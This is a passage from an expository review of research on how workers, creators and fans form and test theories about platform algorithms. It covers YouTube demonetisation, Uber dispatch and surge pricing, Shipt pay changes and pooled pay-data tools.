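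### After a video goes public

Dunna and colleagues studied demonetisation on a much larger scale, following about 355,000 new videos from roughly 9,700 channels between July and September 2020. They found most of the channels through YouTube's Trending page and others through links on Reddit. Because controversial videos seemed more likely to lose their advertising, they included links from political forums and from forums that Reddit had banned or restricted.

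Only a video's creator can see the yellow icon, so the researchers used advertisements to judge whether a video was monetised. At the time, YouTube showed advertisements only on videos that earned their creators money. Their software loaded each video's page five times in a row and looked for the code that places advertisements. If the code was missing all five times, they counted the video as not monetised. They checked every video at least once every two hours, and would have checked more often if YouTube had agreed to relax its limits on automated visits. In November 2020 YouTube began allowing advertisements on videos that earn their creators nothing, so the method no longer works.

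Only about 0.5 percent of the videos lost their advertising after going public, and YouTube later restored it to more than a quarter of those. Large channels did better at both stages.

| Subscribers | Videos demonetised after going public | Share of those later restored | Median time to restored status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 0.47% | 19.9% | 228 hours |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.49% | 30.2% | 133 hours |
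| Over 1 million | 0.33% | 41.2% | 113 hours |

Creators had often complained that YouTube favours big channels, and these figures fit the complaint. YouTube said that its human reviewers prioritise high-traffic videos, which probably explains part of the difference in waiting times. The difference in restorations is harder to interpret, because the researchers couldn't see who had appealed. Big channels may appeal more often or be better at it.

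Demonetisation rates also varied by topic. About 6.4 percent of videos about basketball lost their advertising, probably because of copyright, since many were clips of professional games. Videos about Islam lost it 4.2 percent of the time, and YouTube restored it to hardly any of them. Dunna and colleagues watched some of those videos and couldn't find a reason for the demonetisation. No single title word led to demonetisation every time. "Spiderman" had the highest rate, at 30 percent of 56 videos, and other researchers had found the character in disturbing videos aimed at children.

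For videos that mentioned LGBTQ-related words, the rate was 0.51 percent, almost exactly the average. But that is only about four of 740 videos, so the true rate could easily be twice the average or half of it. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 2019 test.

More importantly, the 2019 testers recorded YouTube's first decision on an unlisted upload, whereas Dunna and colleagues recorded changes after publication. If a creator uploaded "Top 10 Lesbian Couples" as unlisted, saw the yellow icon, changed "Lesbian" to "Celebrity" and then published, Dunna and colleagues would have counted the video as always monetised. If she had published it without advertising, they would have put it with the 11 percent of videos that never carried any. They couldn't analyse that group because they couldn't separate YouTube's decisions from those of creators who had turned advertising off. So a strong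 bias at upload could coexist with no bias afterwards. The software may also have changed in the year between the studies, and YouTube was relying on it more heavily than usual during the pandemic.

Creators also suspect that YouTube recommends a channel less once it has demonetised a video. Dunna and colleagues compared views in the weeks before and after demonetisation for 226 videos. The channels gained about 10 percent fewer views in the second week, while comparable channels gained about 2 percent more. But the drop was clear only for channels with between 100,000 and a million subscribers, and the smallest channels seem to have grown faster, though the estimate is very uncertain. Whatever made the videos unappealing to advertisers may also have deterred viewers.

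### What creators do with the results

In August and September 2021, Kingsley and colleagues recruited 20 creators for interviews about demonetisation. Few of them knew about the 2019 test in any detail, but many believed the theory behind it. One film reviewer left "lesbian" and "LGBT" out of the tags for his video about a period romance between two women, because he worried that they "would trigger something". A creator who had heard of the test planned to check the spreadsheet before every upload.

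This caution is understandable because creators believed that most of a video's views come in the first few days, so even a successful appeal may arrive too late to recover the money. But it leaves the theory untested, much as the drivers' eight-minute rule did. Kingsley and colleagues also point out that if creators stop using "lesbian" in reviews of romantic films, the software will have fewer harmless examples of the word and may go on associating it with sex and violence. If so, a theory that was mistaken at first could become true because creators acted on it.

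Some of the other theories were about money. Creators believed that viewers in poorer countries earn them less because advertisers pay less to reach those viewers, and some avoided making videos that would appeal to them. Others shared links in Discord groups to get members to watch each other's videos, which Kingsley and colleagues warn could trigger YouTube's fake-click detection. The interviews can't show how common any of this is. Most participants were men, and few participants were LGBTQ creators who made LGBTQ videos, the group with the most to say about the 2019 findings.

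Creators can complain in front of an audience, which few drivers can do. One interviewee posted a screenshot of a demonetised video on Twitter and soon learned by email that a manual review had cleared it. Reynolds and Hallinan (2024), in *User-generated accountability*, analysed 250 videos in which creators publicised the platform's failures and harmful policies. A public complaint can get a decision reversed without anyone finding out why the software made it.

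### Fans who work on rankings together

Fans of pop singers try to influence rankings on a scale that a single creator can't match. For *Let's Influence Algorithms Together*, Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025) spent two years with 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, some with more than a million followers. The organisers write tutorials that tell other fans what to like, share or replay. They usually start by collecting tutorials from rival clubs, then try out the advice and keep whatever seems to work for their own members.

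Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, ranks comments by a measure called "heat" and doesn't disclose the formula. Fans worked out that likes, replies and the quality of the commenter's account probably count, so many stack replies under favourable comments, sometimes by the hundred. Organisers believe Weibo may treat fans who lack a paid membership or a record of regular activity as bots and push their comments to the bottom. Some fan clubs therefore let only members who meet both conditions post these replies. Larger clubs can't control who joins in, so they tell everyone not to stack replies.

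The fans are often better at organising than at testing. One organiser heard from a fan who worked at Weibo's parent company that a topic is more likely to trend if people interact with the post at the top of it. She wrote a new tutorial, her followers tried it, and the topic trended for about two hours, which she took as confirmation. But the fans may also have tried harder because they had a promising new tip, and she had no similar topic promoted in the old way for comparison. With thousands of followers, she could have split them at random between two topics and given only one group the tip. Few drivers or creators could run an experiment like that, though a fan club would have to accept promoting one of its own topics less well than it could.

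Fans sometimes find that a rule they believed is wrong. On Bilibili, a Chinese video site, many thought a video needed 100,000 plays within 24 hours, along with enough likes and comments, to reach the trending list. Then they saw videos get there with fewer plays, and others pass 100,000 without appearing. That disproved the simple version of the rule but didn't give them a better one, and an organiser said all they could do was keep experimenting. Bilibili publishes how it counts plays, so fans can follow that rule without guessing. To learn how the trending list works, they would need the company to explain the rule or someone to leak the code.

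Platforms also change their systems in response to fans. Weibo has revised its heat rules several times, and in 2023 the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays, which fans had used to push songs up the chart.

### Whose fault is a bad week?

New creators disagree about how much such testing can achieve. Gallagher and Pecoraro Hernandez (2025) read 144 posts about algorithms on r/NewTubers, a Reddit forum for new YouTube creators. Some members wrote about the algorithm as though it were a person with intentions, and others corrected them.

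Urban (2026), in *Learning the algorithm*, is more sceptical of these efforts. She analysed 179 YouTube videos about the platform's algorithm and found that they tend to present visibility as something creators can improve by watching their figures, adjusting their strategy and staying disciplined. Urban argues that this confuses interpreting the system with controlling it. Creators can study their figures and form theories, but they can't reliably control the outcome, because the software works with probabilities, optimises for several goals at once and keeps changing. They keep trying because the system seems to respond to them, and they come to blame or credit themselves for results they couldn't have controlled.

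The argument is more convincing for recommendations than for demonetisation. In 2019 a creator could fairly reliably get advertising back by changing one word, even if that meant not saying that a film was about lesbians. Nobody can adjust a video's place in the recommendations that precisely. Advice videos are also likely to overstate how much advice can do, so they may not reflect what most creators privately believe. But Kingsley and colleagues interviewed a creator, earning between $100,000 and $149,999 a year, who described much the same reaction to losing visibility. He said, half joking, that he would go through all the stages of despair and ask himself, "what did I do wrong".

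## How accurate are these theories?

Most studies of folk theories never check whether the theories are true, often because the platform hides the rule from researchers too. Researchers can get around this by inventing the ranking rules themselves and seeing whether people work them out, or by looking at whether workers earn more as they gain experience. Occasionally, they can also check theories against a platform's code or internal documents, when these become public years after people started guessing.

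### Guessing a rule in twenty minutes

Popowski and colleagues invented 25 algorithms for ranking political posts from Twitter/X. They recruited 1,250 Americans online and showed each of them a feed ranked by one of the algorithms. Participants could see each post's text, date, likes, replies, retweets and views, but nobody told them what the ranking was based on. They then saw pairs of new posts and guessed which one the algorithm would rank higher. They learned whether each guess was right during the practice round, but not during the final test. Random guessing would get half the pairs right on average. Participants earned $5 for about 20 minutes, plus ten cents for each correct answer above 15 out of 30, so they had some incentive to guess well.

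The researchers expected people to succeed only when a rule was familiar enough to come to mind, amounted to a single idea, and was one that people applied the same way the algorithm did. Five of the 25 rules met all three conditions: most likes, newest first, most toxic, most factual in tone and best written. Participants predicted these correctly 85 percent of the time and the other twenty 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. Even on the hardest of the five, they scored about 80 percent, compared with 62 percent on the easiest of the twenty.

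The software's complexity made little difference to participants' accuracy. GPT-4o, a large language model, scored the posts for writing quality. Nobody could follow its calculations, but most people have a fair idea of what good writing looks like. Counting first-person pronouns takes a few lines of code, yet participants did little better than chance on that rule, presumably because they didn't think to count "I" and "me".

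Participants also described the rule they thought they had seen. Of the roughly 1,000 people who faced the twenty harder rules, only 8 gave a description that closely matched the real rule. The others tended to name whatever a social media post displays most prominently. Among people whose algorithm ignored engagement (likes, replies, retweets and views), 44 percent thought engagement affected the ranking. Another 19 percent wrongly believed posting time mattered, and 17 percent saw a political slant that wasn't there.

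Some people predicted well from a wrong theory. One participant put the post with fewer words on top and got 87 percent right, although her algorithm used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Two others, whose algorithm used the pronoun rule, scored almost perfectly by marking down any post that was 15, 16 or 17 days old. Their theories worked because the features they relied on happened to correlate with the real ones in this collection of posts. The same thing could easily happen to a driver who believes that a high rating brings airport trips. If working early on weekdays both raises her rating and puts her near people with flights to catch, her theory will predict her trips quite well until she switches to evenings.

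When practice questions contradicted their first idea, participants usually added to it. More than fifty people described doing this. One started with posting time, got a few answers wrong, added engagement and then wondered about politics. People like this rarely said how the parts of their theories fitted together, so hardly any ranking could have disproved their theories. Drivers' forums contain plenty of similar theories, in which acceptance rate, rating and hours online all matter, but nobody says how much.

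Participants had only twenty minutes with a feed, worked alone and couldn't run trials of their own, whereas drivers can spend years on the job, compare notes and change what they do. But participants also had some advantages, because their algorithm never changed and someone marked their practice answers. Drivers don't get that feedback, so one who thinks she lost a good trip because of her rating never finds out whether she was right.

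The 54 percent also doesn't estimate how well people understand real platforms, because some of the harder rules were contrived, including one that ranked posts by the share of odd digits in their engagement counts. Still, dispatch that mixes distance, ratings and time online involves more than one idea, and drivers can't see demand at the destination. If the three conditions apply outside social media, which Popowski and colleagues haven't tested, drivers should be poor at working out dispatch and pay, however intelligent they are.

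### What drivers learn from 2,500 trips

A driver can be wrong about how dispatch works and still be good at the job. *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (Cook, Diamond and colleagues, 2018) used Uber's records to follow about 120,000 drivers in Chicago from January 2015 to March 2017. Drivers who had completed more than 2,500 trips earned nearly 14 percent more an hour than drivers in their first 100 trips. Uber paid by the mile and minute, with no bonus for long service, so the experienced drivers must have been doing something differently.

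Where they drove explained much of the difference. When Cook and colleagues compared drivers working in the same parts of the city, the veterans' advantage fell from 14 percent to about 9. Comparing drivers who worked at the same hours of the week hardly changed it. About 6 percent remained after the researchers adjusted for place, time and how drivers refused and cancelled trips. Some of that may have come from drivers running Uber and Lyft at the same time, which Uber's records can't show.

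Most of the rise in Uber drivers' hourly pay with experience seems to come from learning. About two-thirds of new drivers had left within six months, so average pay could also have risen because the better drivers stayed. Cook and colleagues checked this by looking only at drivers who went on to complete at least 1,000 trips, and found that their hourly pay rose with experience in almost the same way.

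The records also bear on the forum advice to refuse distant pickups. Beginners earned roughly 10 percent less in hours when they refused a request than in other hours in the same part of the city at the same time of the week. For drivers with over 2,500 trips, the difference was about 4 percent. The smaller difference suggests that veterans had become better at choosing what to refuse. Neither figure shows that refusing was a mistake, because drivers refuse bad offers, and a driver loses time on a bad offer whether or not they accept it.

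Drivers on UberPeople may not have known why their eight-minute rule worked. It was meant to protect ratings, but until October 2017 Uber paid nothing for the drive to the passenger, however long it was. That was a good reason to refuse distant pickups even if they had no effect on ratings.

Experienced drivers drove only slightly faster than beginners, even though faster drivers earned more. Among drivers in the same area at the same hour, those who drove 10 percent faster earned between 4 and 5 percent more an hour, partly because the measure of speed also captures a better choice of route. Most drivers either never noticed this or decided that the extra money wasn't worth the risk of a speeding ticket.

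The 14 percent earnings advantage is good evidence that drivers acquire useful knowledge, but most of the knowledge the researchers could identify was about Chicago. A driver can know which streets are busy on a Friday night without having a theory of how Uber assigns rides. The advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because earnings were measured before fuel and Uber's fee. These drivers also knew the pay formula, so the study doesn't show how much experience affects earnings under dynamic pay.

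An earlier version of the paper identifies two of its five authors, Cook and Hall, as Uber employees and a third, List, as affiliated with both Uber and the University of Chicago. The other two were at Stanford. The main conclusion, that discrimination does not explain why men earned more than women, is convenient for Uber. That doesn't make it wrong, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis without the company's records.

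### Is it worth chasing a surge?

The forum members who advised ignoring surges were right that most last only minutes, at least in 2015. *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2015) reports a sock-puppet audit, in which the researchers probed the system through accounts they controlled. They wrote software that imitated 43 copies of Uber's passenger app and spread them in a grid across midtown Manhattan for two weeks, then across downtown San Francisco for another two. Every five seconds, each copy recorded the surge multiplier, the estimated wait and the positions of the eight nearest cars. To check that this would catch most of the cars, they tried the same method on a simulation they had built from New York's taxi records, and it caught 97 percent of the taxis.

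Uber recalculated surge prices every five minutes. In February 2015, about 40 percent of surges lasted five minutes and another 20 percent lasted ten. Fewer than 10 percent lasted more than 20 minutes. A driver ten minutes away who set off as soon as a surge began would therefore have arrived too late about 60 percent of the time.

By April, a bug was making 40 percent of surges seem to last less than a minute. Uber's servers were sending individual passengers the previous period's price for 20 or 30 seconds at a time, which split one surge into several. Most surges lasted under five minutes according to the paper's introduction, and under ten according to its conclusion. The February figures fit the longer estimate better.

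Chen and colleagues also tried to predict surges five minutes ahead from the number of cars, the demand, the wait time and the current price. Their best models explained between 43 and 57 percent of the variation, depending on the city, which isn't much for a driver to rely on. The broad pattern was easier to learn, and a driver can plan around it without knowing the exact multiplier. In San Francisco, fares roughly doubled in the weekday morning rush and rose again at two in the morning, when the bars close.

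None of this shows that chasing surges loses money. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018) had better evidence on that, because a failure in part of Uber's system hid the surge map from some drivers in ten large cities. They compared changes in these drivers' behaviour and revenue with changes among drivers who still had the map. In an invented example, drivers who lost the map went from $30 to $20 a shift on surged trips, while the others went from $30 to $28 because the evening was quiet. The quiet evening would explain $2 of the $10 drop, so losing the map cost drivers $8 a shift.

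According to Lu and colleagues, seeing the surge map drew drivers toward higher prices and raised their revenue on surged trips by up to 70 percent. It also explained between 10 and 60 percent of their decisions about where to position themselves. These findings are hard to reconcile with a rule to ignore surges altogether. But 70 percent is the highest estimate, and it applies only to surged trips. If those trips would have brought in $20 of a $150 shift without the map, a 70 percent increase adds $14, or about 9 percent of the shift's revenue, and less if the driver missed ordinary trips while heading to the surge.

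The outage may also have made the map seem more useful than it is, because drivers who could still see it had fewer rivals heading for the same place. On a normal evening every driver has the map, so each one probably gains less from it. The paper uses Uber's records, and Uber lists it among its own research publications.

The independent audit was less encouraging. When one area had a higher surge than its neighbours, slightly more cars came online there, but in five of the six areas Chen and colleagues could compare, cars already there became more likely to leave. They suggest that high prices put passengers off, leaving drivers with nobody to collect. In ProPublica's *Uber's Surge Pricing May Not Lead to a Surge in Drivers*, Wilson says, "So the drivers actually drive away from the surge." Uber replied that surges did attract drivers and that the audit relied on "extremely limited, public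 data".

Uber gave each car a new identification number whenever it came online, so the researchers couldn't follow a driver from one trip to the next or see what anyone earned. They couldn't use the driver app either, because Uber required drivers to agree in writing not to collect data from it. The two studies don't really contradict each other, because the map can help the driver who gets to a surge first even if the surge leaves other drivers there without passengers.

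The forum rule is therefore too strong, but a weaker version, that drivers should go to a surge only if it is close, looks sensible. Many drivers may do this already. Ashkrof and Correia (2022), in *On the Relocation Behaviour of Ride-sourcing Drivers*, asked 576 US drivers to choose between hypothetical options, and found that surge pricing attracted them but distance put them off. Drivers may choose differently at work than in a questionnaire. The facts behind the rule also change. By 2018, according to Cook and colleagues, Uber was updating surge prices every two minutes instead of every five.

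Drivers who resent surge pricing in general may have a point. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing* (2025) uses Uber data and an economic model to compare surge pricing with a uniform price that Uber sets for all times and places. Passengers gain the equivalent of 3.57 percent of gross revenue from surge pricing, while drivers as a group lose the equivalent of 0.98 percent. Drivers who work long hours lose the most, especially women. An individual driver can still benefit from a particular surge.

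### Leaked documents and published code

Search marketers, who are paid to get websites higher in Google's results, had argued for years that Google scores whole websites as well as single pages, and that it uses people's clicks to rank results. Google's representatives had publicly denied or played down both claims. In May 2024, about 2,500 pages of internal documentation for Google Search became public, and Google confirmed they were genuine. The pages described a field called "siteAuthority" and several kinds of click data.

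The documents only partly supported the marketers' theories. They listed what Google stored, but didn't show how much each item counted or whether the current ranking system used it. Google warned against drawing conclusions from information that might be incomplete or out of date. A marketer who had said that clicks matter could feel vindicated, but still couldn't tell whether they matter more than links. And since marketers had proposed hundreds of ranking factors over the years, some were bound to turn up in a list of several thousand fields.

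Twitter went further in March 2023, when it published much of its ranking code. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, a newsletter article from May 2026, recalls that one file gave weights for different reactions to a post. A reply that the author then engaged with counted for +75, and a report for about −369. Each weight multiplied the software's estimate of how likely that reaction was, roughly as follows:

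score = (weight of reaction 1 × its probability) + (weight of reaction 2 × its probability) + …

If the software estimated a 2 percent chance that a post would draw such a reply, it added 1.5 points (75 × 0.02). An estimated 0.4 percent chance of a report subtracted almost as much (369 × 0.004 ≈ 1.48).

Users who believed that conversation helps a post and reports hurt it were therefore right. Few of them could have guessed how large these effects were, or that the score also depended on reactions the software predicted. A user could not have worked out the scoring by comparing the likes on her posts with their reach.

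X, formerly Twitter, has since replaced that system. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the company published new code on 20 January 2026, built on a transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) adapted from the Grok-1 model. The new system still ranks posts by the probability that a user will engage with them, but it no longer relies on features that engineers designed by hand. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised monthly updates with notes for developers, and X published the code again on 15 May.

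The new code is shorter, but users can learn less from it. Many want to know whether a particular feature of a post, such as a link, reduces their readership. Someone could look for such a penalty in a system with hand-written rules, but in the new one it would be spread across the numbers the model learned in training, and the only way to find it would be to run the model on matched posts with and without links. *X just open-sourced its algorithm* (2026) says that the May release contained only a small demonstration model and that X withheld the one it uses, though this commentary should be read with some caution because it relies on the opinions of several language models. If that's right, outsiders can read how the system is put together but can't test how it treats a given post.

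### Fifty good weeks

Suppose 1,000 drivers hear that restarting the phone at midnight brings better trips, and they all try it for a week. Even if restarting does nothing, about 50 of them will, by luck alone, have a week that ranks in the top 5% of their weeks for profit. Those 50 are pleased and post about it on the forum, while the other 950 say nothing.

Someone reading the thread finds 50 success stories and no failures, so the trick seems to work every time, even though it succeeded in only 50 of 1,000 attempts. The drivers would have had the same 5 percent success rate without it. The posts may all be honest and accurate, but nobody knows how many people tried the trick, so readers can't tell whether it worked 50 times out of 1,000 or 50 times out of 60.

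If the 50 lucky drivers keep using the trick the following week, two or three of them will have another good week and will probably become the forum's experts on it. For the other 47 or so, the trick will seem to stop working. Many of them will conclude that Uber noticed and changed the software, as the former full-time driver did when his method for catching surges failed. They would conclude the same if the trick had been real and Uber had stopped it.

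Drivers could avoid this by signing up before they try a trick and reporting back whatever happens. If 1,000 drivers signed up and tossed coins to decide who would restart their phones, about 25 good weeks in each half would suggest that the trick was useless. A group of 20 friends would learn almost nothing by counting good weeks, because they could expect only one among them. Drivers would learn more from the same effort by comparing everyone's average pay.

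Uber doesn't have this problem, because its records include the drivers who kept quiet and those who quit. Cook and colleagues could therefore use those records to check whether the 14 percent difference was only due to which drivers stayed. Most of the evidence in favour of drivers' knowledge also comes from records that drivers can't see.

### Which beliefs hold up

Workers are most often right when they believe that something has changed. Shipt shoppers suspected that a new formula had cut their pay, and the records they pooled later confirmed this for many of them. UK drivers who thought that Uber was keeping more of the fare were also right on average, according to PPC Land's summary of the study by Binns and colleagues. Workers can notice changes like these without a theory of the software if they remember what the same work used to pay. Luck can still mislead them, because a trick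 that only seemed to work by chance will also seem to stop working.

People who believe an algorithm favours one group have often noticed a real difference but explained it wrongly. Men driving for Uber in Chicago, for example, earned about 4 percent more per hour than women. A woman who concluded that the dispatch software favoured men would probably have been wrong, because the gap disappeared once Cook and colleagues accounted for where and when people drove, how fast, and how much experience they had. YouTube creators also noticed a real gap between large and small channels, but its cause is still unclear.

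People are much worse at saying which input matters, as the 8 correct answers from about 1,000 participants suggest. They do better when they can change one thing and keep everything else the same, as the creators who tested words in empty videos did. Search marketers also did fairly well on clicks, although they had thousands of websites and many years to work with. Even then, they identified an input but not its weight.

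Beliefs about what a company intends are the hardest to check, and the evidence has gone against several of them. Press reports had accused Uber of filling the passenger app's map with "phantom" cars to make the service look busier. Chen and colleagues found no sign of this in either city they studied, where the cars came and went with the time of day as real ones would, though they couldn't rule it out in places with few drivers. They also found that two passengers in the same spot could see different surge prices. After the researchers sent Uber their logs, its engineers traced this to a bug that was sending out old prices. The differences looked very much like Uber charging each person as much as it could, but the lower prices went to customers at random.

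There is also evidence against the belief that surge pricing exists to extract more money from each ride. *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing* estimates that it lowers Uber's current profits by 0.5 percent of gross revenue, compared with a uniform price. Uber may accept a small loss now to keep passengers who would otherwise leave, but a model of prices can't show what its managers intended; that would require their emails or testimony.

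## What does pooled pay data show that one worker cannot see?

A worker who reads her pay statement closely may catch a mistake in it, but she can't tell how many other people have had the same mistake. Armin Samii had this problem in July 2020, when he was an unemployed computer scientist delivering for Uber Eats by bicycle in Pittsburgh. He accepted a job that he expected to take 20 minutes at most, but it was a four-mile ride up one of the city's steepest hills. Marshall (2021), in *Gig Workers Gather Their Own Data to Check the Algorithm’s Math*, reports that Uber paid him for one mile, the straight-line distance. Samii told Salon that Uber denied the error at first, then admitted it on the phone and paid him another $4 (*Programmers say Uber Eats is systematically underpaying their workers*, 2020).

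In August Samii wrote UberCheats, a free Chrome extension that let other couriers check their trips. According to Vice's *Uber Shuts Down App That Told Drivers If Uber Underpaid Them*, it looked up the distance between each trip's start and end on Google Maps and compared it with the distance Uber had paid for. After about a week, Samii told Salon that the paid distance was too short on 25 to 30 percent of the trips, by about 2.5 miles on average. Murgia (2024), in *The delivery rider who took on his faceless boss*, gives a later total of about 6,000 trips, of which 17 percent seemed to be underpaid. The share probably dropped because the first couriers to install the tool already suspected a problem.

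The pooled trips also count against Samii's guess that Uber measured distance in a straight line. A straight line is shorter than almost any route by road, so if Uber had measured every trip that way, the tool should have flagged most of them. It flagged one in six, which looks more like an occasional fault. Uber told Salon that it worked to make each price reflect distance, effort and time, and that couriers saw the price before accepting, but this doesn't explain why a statement would list one mile for a four-mile trip.

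### Five dollars plus 7.5 percent

The best-documented case of pooling comes from Shipt, which Target owns. In early 2020, Shipt began moving some shoppers from its old rate of $5 an order plus 7.5 percent of the bill to an undisclosed formula based on effort, known as V2. Shipt said V2 was fairer. Willy Solis, a shopper, estimated in Modern Retail's *Shipt shoppers are the latest entrants in the growing gig workers rights movement* that it had cut hourly pay by nearly 30 percent.

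Shoppers could see their past orders in the app but couldn't export them, so organizers working with the non-profit Coworker.org asked for screenshots and typed each order into a spreadsheet. Because some shoppers had hundreds of orders, this took many hours and left the organizers no time to tell contributors anything about their own pay.

Calacci and Pentland (2022), in *Bargaining with the Black-Box*, describe the tool they built with the organizers to replace the typing. Shoppers texted screenshots to a phone number, and software read the date, bill, pay and tip from each one. The organizers chose text messages over a website because many shoppers don't own a computer. After sending ten orders, a shopper could text "PAY" to learn her average pay and what the old rule would have paid her, or "TIPS" to see how much of her income came from tips. "METRO" gave average pay in her area if at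 least ten other contributors worked there.

The software sometimes dropped a digit and read $16 as $6, which would look like a $10 pay cut, so Calacci and Pentland kept only orders where the pay and the tip added up to the recorded total. They also removed orders that paid more than $55 before tips, orders with bills over $500, and workers who had sent fewer than ten orders. These filters reduced the data from 5,684 orders by 201 workers to 5,271 orders by 140 workers, removing 7 percent of the orders but 30 percent of the workers.

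The filters could miss an order with a misread customer bill, because the bill isn't part of the sum they checked. The $55 limit may also have removed some real raises. Under the old rule, an order with a $500 bill paid $42.50, so any correctly read order that paid over $55 paid the shopper at least $12.50 more than before, either from V2 or from a bonus.

The app didn't show which rule Shipt had used for an order, so Calacci and Pentland inferred it from the amount. For each order they calculated

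pay under the old rule = $5 + 0.075 × customer's bill

and counted the order as V2 if Shipt had paid anything else. They give five orders as a sample:

| Customer's bill | Pay under the old rule | Actual pay | Difference | Inferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $170.03 | $17.75 | $17.75 | none | Old |
| $68.09 | $10.11 | $10.11 | none | Old |
| $115.39 | $13.65 | $13.65 | none | Old |
| $187.55 | $19.07 | $14.00 | −$5.07 | V2 |
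| $317.30 | $28.80 | $25.52 | −$3.28 | V2 |

Under the old rule, the shopper would have earned $5 plus 7.5 percent of the $187.55 order, or $19.07. Shipt paid her $14.00, which is $5.07 less, so it must have used V2.

The method worked because Shipt had published the old rule and every screenshot showed the bill, the only number the rule used. If the old rule had depended on driving time, the screenshots would have been of little use.

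### A raise on average and a cut for many

Calacci and Pentland identified 3,119 V2 orders, which paid $13.58 on average, and 2,152 orders under the old rule, which paid $12.36. The two groups contain different orders, so the $1.22 difference may simply reflect larger V2 orders. Compared with what the old rule would have paid for the same orders, V2 paid the average worker $0.57 more per order.

Even so, about 41 percent of the workers earned less under V2 than they would have under the old rule. (The paper gives both 41 and 42 percent, which is 57 to 59 people.) Half of those who earned less lost at least 10 percent. Almost a third of all workers earned more, and the rest presumably saw little change or had few V2 orders.

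A shopper could have calculated her own loss, but she couldn't have known that many other shoppers were also losing money even though average pay had risen. Shipt told Gizmodo in October 2020 that average base pay had stayed consistent, which can be true even if two in five shoppers take a pay cut.

Calacci and Pentland describe the $0.57 as an 8 percent rise, but on an order that pays about $13 it is only a little over 4 percent. They may have averaged the workers' percentage changes. If one shopper goes from $8 to $10 an order and another from $16 to $15, average pay rises by 50 cents, or about 4 percent, but the average of the two percentage changes (+25 and −6) is more than 9 percent. The 8 percent figure may instead be left over from an earlier draft. *Bargaining with the algorithm*, Calacci's early write-up with data from 94 workers, put the average rise at $0.99 an order, which would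 be about 8 percent.

That write-up also found that 41 percent of workers had lost money, as did Coworker.org's *Data Shows Shipt’s “Black-Box” Algorithm Reduces Pay of 40% of Workers*, which drew on 213 shoppers. The three counts include many of the same people, so they aren't independent evidence, but they suggest that the result doesn't depend much on the choice of filters.

The pooled data also showed how Shipt introduced V2. Some workers had V2 orders as early as February, while others were still earning under the old rule in mid-October, so two shoppers arguing in a forum that summer about whether pay had changed could both have been right. Calacci and Pentland found no pattern in who switched when, and a few workers went back and forth between the two rules.

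The estimates of hourly pay are much rougher. Calacci and Pentland measured each working day from the first delivery to the last, and found that Shipt paid less than the state minimum wage on 35 percent of days. The measured time includes breaks and work on other apps, which makes hourly pay look too low, but omits the shopping before the first delivery, which has the opposite effect. The figures also exclude tips, which averaged about $10 an order, although about a quarter of orders had none.

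### What the screenshots couldn't settle

Calacci and Pentland didn't try to recover the V2 formula, and the screenshots would hardly have allowed it, because they showed neither the shopping time nor the distance driven. The size of a bill is a poor guide to effort, since $187.55 could buy sixty groceries or one vacuum cleaner. That mismatch may also explain why some workers lost pay. If V2 really paid for effort, shoppers whose orders were expensive but quick would earn less than before. Both pay cuts in the sample were on large bills, which fits, but two orders are far too few to draw a conclusion from. The only other thing Calacci and Pentland knew about each worker was location, which had no clear connection with who lost pay.

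They did find that the workers who lost overall kept losing week after week from August to October, and they took this as a sign that V2 put certain shoppers at a disadvantage. It may have, but this is weak evidence because they chose these workers by their overall losses. Even if luck decided the pay on every order, the workers with the worst totals would, as a group, have done badly in most weeks. A better test would be to choose the workers who lost in August and see how they did in September.

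Shoppers who suspected a pay cut had more reason to send in screenshots. Shipt raised a similar objection, telling Modern Retail that the study relied on a very small number of self-identified shoppers. The 140 volunteers can't show what proportion of Shipt's workforce of about 200,000 lost money. But each volunteer's pay can still be compared with what the old rule would have paid for the same orders, and nearly 60 of them earned less.

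The comparison covers only completed orders. If a shopper turned down an order because V2 offered too little, the data don't include the $15 or so she would have earned under the old rule.

### What Uber keeps

Uber drivers need more than a list of fares to copy the Shipt method, because the old formula also uses each trip's miles and minutes and the rates for that city and year. FairFare, a web app for drivers, measures the take rate instead. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built it with a union (*FairFare*, 2025), which Schwarz identifies as Colorado Independent Drivers United (*New tool drives gig workers toward wage transparency*, 2025). Several of the researchers have also published as the Workers' Algorithm Observatory, a Princeton group that helps gig workers collect data and investigate platforms' algorithms, with funding from the Mozilla Foundation. A later study of whether Uber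 tailors pay to individual drivers also used the Observatory's data.

The union had failed to get a transparency bill through the state legislature in 2023. Some organizers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The union first wanted to study misleading bonus offers, but drivers would have had to take screenshots, often while driving, before the offers vanished within 15 to 30 seconds. The union settled on the take rate because members kept hearing from passengers who had paid far more than the driver received.

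The researchers first planned to put a code in each car that passengers could scan to enter what they had paid. Drivers rejected this because a passenger might complain and Uber might deactivate the driver. The researchers then found Argyle, a company that retrieves gig workers' pay records from their platform accounts, with the workers' permission. Its records for Uber included the passenger's price. To check them, one researcher who drove for Uber gave another several rides, and the records matched what both had seen in the app. The Lyft records didn't include the passenger's price, so FairFare covered only Uber.

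Once a driver links an account, the software collects the full trip history and calculates for each ride

take rate = Uber's fees ÷ (passenger's price − tip) × 100

leaving out bonuses, tolls and taxes. It drops rides with a negative take rate, where Uber gave the passenger a discount and lost money. That makes the average take rate somewhat higher than it would be if every ride counted.

The union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 rides between 2017 and 2024. On the average ride, the passenger paid $24.71, Uber kept $7.44, and the driver earned $13.60 plus a $2.82 tip. Calacci and colleagues report an average take rate of 30 percent, but give 33 percent where they compare it with drivers' guesses. Their formula gives 34 percent when applied to the average amounts. As with the Shipt figures, the rate depends on whether one averages the percentages or the dollars.

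All three figures are well below the drivers' average guess of 55 percent but above the 21 percent they considered fair. The drivers may have guessed too high because they heard about prices from passengers. A passenger who has paid $80 for a $30 ride is likely to complain to the driver, while one who got a bargain has no reason to mention it.

Schwarz reports that take rates on individual rides varied widely around the average, from about 10 percent to as high as 80. They also changed over time, reaching about 44 percent in 2021 and 2022 and falling to about 24 percent in 2024. Calacci and colleagues couldn't say how much of this came from Uber's switch to dynamic pay, because Uber doesn't disclose when it changed its pricing in each place.

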